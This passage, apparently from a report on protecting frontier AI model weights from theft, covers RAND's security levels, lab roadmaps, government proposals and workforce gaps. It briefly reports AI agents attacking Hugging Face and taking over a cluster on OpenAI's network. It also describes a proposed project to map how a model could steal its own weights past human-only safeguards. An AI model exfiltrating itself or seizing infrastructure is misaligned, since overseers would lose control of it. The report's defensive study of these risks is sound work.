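3. Let fewer people have access to them.
4. Make it harder to copy weights through the tools that people use to work with the model.
5. Set up a programme against insider threats.
6. Build several layers of defence, in case some fail.
7. Hire outside red teams that can imitate realistic attackers.
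8. Use confidential computing.

RAND thought a lab could achieve most of these within about a year if it prioritized them. Confidential computing would be harder, but the industry strongly agreed on its value.

RAND does not rank the eight, but it makes sense to move the weights onto fewer systems early, because a lab has to harden, watch and test every system that holds a copy. Going from 40 systems to four would let the lab put ten times as much effort into each.

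Ordinary measures like these deserve priority over exotic ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance each year of having its model stolen through a forgotten copy, and a 5% chance of losing it to a state's side-channel attack. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95, or about 34%. Stopping the side-channel attack completely would lower this to 30%, while halving the risk from forgotten copies would lower it to about 19%.

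In October 2024 Anthropic published plans that covered much of RAND's list. They included decoy weights, research tools that give no direct access to the real weights, and searches of its offices for listening devices. But RAND's one-year timeline has turned out to be optimistic. In December 2026, two and a half years after the report, the *Financial Times*' sources still put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3.

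### What has to start early

RAND also named three measures that labs should begin soon because they could take around five years. These are physical limits on the data leaving machines that hold weights, hardware that stores weights and lets users do nothing but run the model, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Five years from RAND's report is 2029, the end of the period in which the SL5 Task Force hopes to give labs the option of SL5. The Task Force therefore starts with buildings and chips, because labs can't speed up that work later.

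If a lab must climb several security levels within a few years, RAND advises it to start the slow measures from the higher levels while it finishes the lower levels. But both kinds of work need experienced security engineers.

Sella Nevo's answer is to bring in the US government. In Nevo's proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, the White House would coordinate the work of defence, intelligence and research agencies over two to three years. The main steps are:

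- **Software:** The National Security Agency would share its methods for finding flaws with labs. DARPA would extend its work on rewriting code and start a formal verification programme for frontier AI.
- **Hardware:** The government would release some of the anti-tamper technology it has so far kept to itself, and set up sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware.
- **People:** Agencies would design background checks for staff with sensitive access. This might need changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent.
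- **Buildings:** A feasibility study would come first, then small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies.
- **Testing:** Every three months, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with real unknown flaws and physical break-ins.

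The pilot sites are the most useful part of this plan. They would reveal design mistakes before anyone spends tens of billions, and a lab could move a model there in an emergency if it discovers after training that the model needs much stronger protection.

Nevo argues that companies won't pay for all this themselves because they bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state hid a back door in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. The US government doesn't appear to have adopted the sprint as a single programme. But Nevo designed each action to be useful on its own, and a few, such as DARPA's work on code, were already under way.

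### Anthropic's moonshots

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates and some details blacked out. When the roadmap began in February 2026, the company promised to launch "moonshot" projects, meaning ambitious and possibly unconventional security research. By April it had chosen two: a mock research environment under extreme security, and "provable inference", its name at the time for inference verification.

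Anthropic planned to finish the first phase by 15 May. On 5 May, it postponed the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could speed up ordinary hardening work. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive. Anthropic's May roadmap gives both 15 September and 30 September as targets, but the company later said that 15 September was a typing error.

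On 19 October Anthropic judged that it had broadly met both goals.

| Project | What Anthropic says it did | What it left out or hasn't published |
|---|---|---|
| Mock research environment | Built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security; listed the controls it needs and began putting them into production | Matching physical security; how much productivity the isolation costs |
| Provable inference, now called inference verification | Built a prototype that checks real production output; added digital signatures to all internal token traffic, which caught one harmless fault | Error rates; how much data a thief could still hide |

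The second result is more encouraging because Anthropic has now tried inference verification on production traffic, which the published research on open models couldn't do. Anthropic hasn't said whether the prototype re-runs answers with their original seeds, so outsiders can't compare it with the published method.

The main question is how much isolation would reduce productivity. Anthropic ran workloads in the mock environment to test this, but other labs can't use the figures to plan until it publishes them. The company now intends to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests that it has become less sceptical about isolation for finished models, though not necessarily for research.

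Anthropic has two remaining security goals. By 1 January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for signs of theft or sabotage. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements, which now includes physical security for data centres because the company is building its own. But Anthropic also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The models that most need protection could therefore exist before the deadline for its largest security goal.

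### From commitments to goals

The roadmap came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. This version dropped the promise to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before its safeguards were ready, and replaced many fixed commitments with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. It said one company might be unable to reach the higher levels of security, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if a careful lab paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

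Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at roughly SL4 is now in the industry column, for models that could automate research or replace rare weapons experts. Anthropic promises to do more only in certain situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
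|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

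In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. He also objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments for safety are strong enough, so the policy depends on trust. A companion post with the same title lists the commitments Anthropic abandoned, including a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

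Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive measures. They would rather have an honest plan than a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. But 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its roadmap.

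That suggestion would help weight security in particular. The moonshot deadline slipped by four and a half months because other work needed the same resources. Anthropic disclosed and explained the delay, which is more than an internal plan would have required. A promise of minimum staffing might have prevented the delay.

### What OpenAI and Google put first

OpenAI's current priorities follow from its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped frontier-model research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the new environments first.

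OpenAI now requires code written by a model to run in stronger isolation. It has also designed its network controls so that one break-in isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut permanent privileges, and is building AI tools that continually attack its defences. The strictest rules cover models with advanced hacking skills, including Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" level.

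These measures mainly target AI models, but they would also hinder a human thief who took over a research program. They do less to stop an employee who is allowed to handle the weights or someone who breaks into a data centre.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also revising its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but Nevo criticised it for including no specific security commitments, even for models that make chemical or biological terrorism much more likely. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the company's safety and security measures for the EU's code of practice.

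Nevo also criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, since SL2 doesn't stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) has since raised the standard for models with serious misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. RAND would put most of those attackers at OC3, so Google is now aiming close to SL3 without adopting it by name.

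| Agenda | First steps | Attacker it has in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's urgent list | Gather copies, cut access, harden interfaces | A wide range, including insiders | About a year for most steps |
| SL5 Task Force | Buildings, networks and chips | Top-priority state operations | Option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 |
| Nevo's sprint | Government research, then small pilot sites | The most capable states | Two to three years |
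| Anthropic's roadmap | Many ordinary improvements; central records | Most attackers today, the best-resourced later | January and July 2027 |
| OpenAI's August plan | Isolate research work from the internet | Its own models, and intruders | Under way; no end date |
| Google's framework | Security Level 2+ for misuse risks | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | When a model reaches the relevant level of ability |

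Much of the disagreement is about when dangerous models will arrive. If they arrive in 2027, a secure building that opens in 2029 will be too late to protect them, and Anthropic was right to put ordinary hardening first. If they arrive in 2030, a lab that spent three years only on hardening will have strong ordinary defences but no building secure enough for a model that a state badly wants. Nobody knows the date, so it seems wise for a lab to put most of its people on hardening and reserve a small team for long-term projects such as the building.

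### About 120 people

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, looked for important security problems that too few people were working on and shortlisted five. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on these five problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time.

Chaver listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. The study was "relatively shallow" by Chaver's own description, and probably missed independent and unpublished research. It may therefore leave out much of what labs do internally. Chaver also gave a separate estimate for each type of work, splitting the first problem into theft and tampering:

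| Problem | Example of the work | People who had contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping theft of weights and methods | Putting SL5 into practice | 30–40 |
| Stopping tampering with models | Checking where training data came from | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models | Identity checks; limits built into chips | 2–10 |
| Verifying what large computing clusters do | Checking claims about training runs | 20–30 |
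| Using AI workers that nobody fully trusts | Narrow permissions for AI agents | 5–15 |
| Catching AI systems that run without permission | Monitoring networks and computing use inside labs | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, and the midpoint of 119 fits the total. If people who work on preventing theft spend the same share of their time on it as the whole group does, the 30 to 40 contributors amount to about 10 to 20 full-time workers. The proof of the seL4 kernel took around 20 person-years, so a project of that size would occupy all of them for one to two years.

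Better-known areas have more people working on them. Chaver counted 150 to 200 people in critical infrastructure security and 120 to 150 working on AI-generated code. The smallest number in the table is for the problem OpenAI faced in July 2026, when agents took over a cluster on its network.

*Securing AI from exfiltration*, on the Multiplier site, suggests two projects that a few people could begin. One is to map how a model might steal its own weights from a lab at SL3 or SL4. A team could start with an ordinary coding agent's permissions and list every step, from finding the weights to running them on an outside machine. It would then mark the safeguards that only work against humans, such as background checks.

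The other is to design new network protocols for inference servers. A protocol is a set of rules for what machines may send each other. One version might allow only numbered answers made of valid tokens, with no optional fields. A thief would then have fewer places to hide data, and a simple program could check every message.

### From a study to a working defence

Chaver describes three stages between an idea and its use. A policy group defines a problem and proposes solutions, a technical organisation turns those solutions into something usable, and labs adopt the result. Labs might do this by buying it, following an industry standard, using open-source software or obeying a law.

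The whole process, from proposal to development, has worked at least once. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, promoted the idea of chips that can verify their location. The US government's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. RAND's report on securing model weights also spread quickly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies. But using RAND's terms is much easier than building what its security levels SL4 or SL5 require.

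| Stage | Who is working on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy study | RAND, IAPS | People who know both security and policy, ideally with experience in a lab or government |
| Prototype | Labs, the SL5 Task Force, Intelligence Security Laboratories, Irregular | More technical groups outside the labs; testers with the skills of a state's hackers |
| Adoption | The SL5 Task Force, start-ups, some policy groups | Regular industry meetings; standards ready to become law |

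The middle stage is the weakest. Labs' security teams concentrate on urgent needs, and many proposals have no outside group to build them. An outside group also needs advice from someone who knows a lab's systems, or it may build something that no lab can use. Inference verification probably benefited from such a connection, since someone who co-wrote the first paper on it works at Anthropic, which had a prototype within a year.

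Chaver suggests three kinds of organisation, each suited to different projects. A non-profit could build things that every lab needs but none would pay for alone, such as an egress limiter with a mathematical proof. A consultancy such as Amodo Design could build a prototype, such as a shielded rack, to someone else's specification. A start-up such as Irregular has to find customers, so it learns early whether labs want its product. But Chaver warns that there may be a large gap between what customers buy today and what SL5 requires.

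### Money and training

Coefficient Giving offers grants to people who want to move into this field or prepare to start an organisation. It also invites proposals for new organisations and larger projects, and is interested in funding training and places where security engineers can meet. Heron gives career advice to people in information security. Multiplier runs Navigators, an incubator for people who could lead new projects, and MATS has offered research places with the SL5 Task Force.

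These routes may not supply the people who are hardest to find, because a short training programme can't replace ten years' experience of defending a large network. Chaver thinks the field most needs mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, large cloud companies or national security, along with specialists in AI hardware and infrastructure. It also needs people who can write standards or found organisations.

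Newcomers can still do useful work on some of these projects. A few researchers with open models could measure how much of a model's ability distillation transfers, or how training suffers when two sites rarely exchange data. Designing a key server for a frontier lab, or testing one the way a state would attack it, needs much more experience.

### The case against heavy spending

Critics can argue that no lab will ever keep a determined state from getting the weights, so strict security costs money and achieves little. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Chaver mentions a similar argument about AI, that a superintelligent system would get around any defence, so people should work only on making it safe.

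This is a good reason not to promise SL5 for a public chatbot, but it doesn't justify stopping at SL2, because criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees are much easier to stop than a state's best hackers. Even the most capable states can give top priority to only a few operations at a time, so a lab that can resist any lower-priority attack has removed most of the danger. On AI, Chaver replies that security matters most if models become dangerous before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe. Security would then have to hold against models that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent.

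A more practical objection is that security slows a lab down while its rivals carry on. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. It said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Its monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. If OpenAI monitored all its inference, the same chips could run about 17% less of it.

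Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a theft would do. Suppose strict security slows a lab by 10% for a year, or about five weeks, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The time lost equals the expected time saved if the security lowers the chance of theft that year by 20 percentage points, since a fifth of 26 weeks is also about five weeks. This counts only the lab's own lead. If a stolen model could help someone make a weapon, stricter security would be justified even if it reduced the risk much less.

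Nevo answers this objection by proposing to develop the tools now and switch them on only if they become necessary. This would avoid most of the slowdown, but it works only if the warning comes early enough. The SL5 Task Force aims for a lab to be able to switch within six months. Anthropic estimates that research could speed up dramatically in early 2027, which leaves less than six months. A rule that applied to every lab would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage, which is why Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but won't promise to meet it alone.

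Open-weight models also weaken the case for security. Anyone can download them, and the best are only months behind the leading private models. RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that is already public, and that a lab should consider whether similar abilities are available elsewhere. By this argument, security protects a lead of perhaps six months, and a stolen model quickly loses value.

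That lowers the value of guarding old models more than it does for new ones. It also makes delays more useful, because if a thief needs two months to get past an egress limit, a third of a six-month lead has passed by the time they have the model. The lead also depends partly on security, since rivals who can steal or distil a model will catch up sooner. If AI begins to automate research, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now.

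Better engineering can't answer Chaver's warning that stronger security might help a small group concentrate power, or push a rival state towards a pre-emptive strike. A company or government that alone controls a very capable model, in a facility few people may enter, is hard for anyone else to keep in check. A rival that can no longer steal the model might sabotage the data centre instead.

Security has already reduced openness at Anthropic in a small way. Until July 2026, the company's policy was to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a redacted version. The company said some of the contents were too sensitive to share so widely as it grew.

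A lab can keep its weights secret without hiding how it uses them. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review risk reports on highly capable models if the public version omits important information. Its recommendations for the industry would also restrict misuse by insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Two-party authorisation can help restrict such misuse if the second person is free to refuse. A lab that asks for money to build a sealed data centre should therefore have to say who outside its leadership can see what happens inside.
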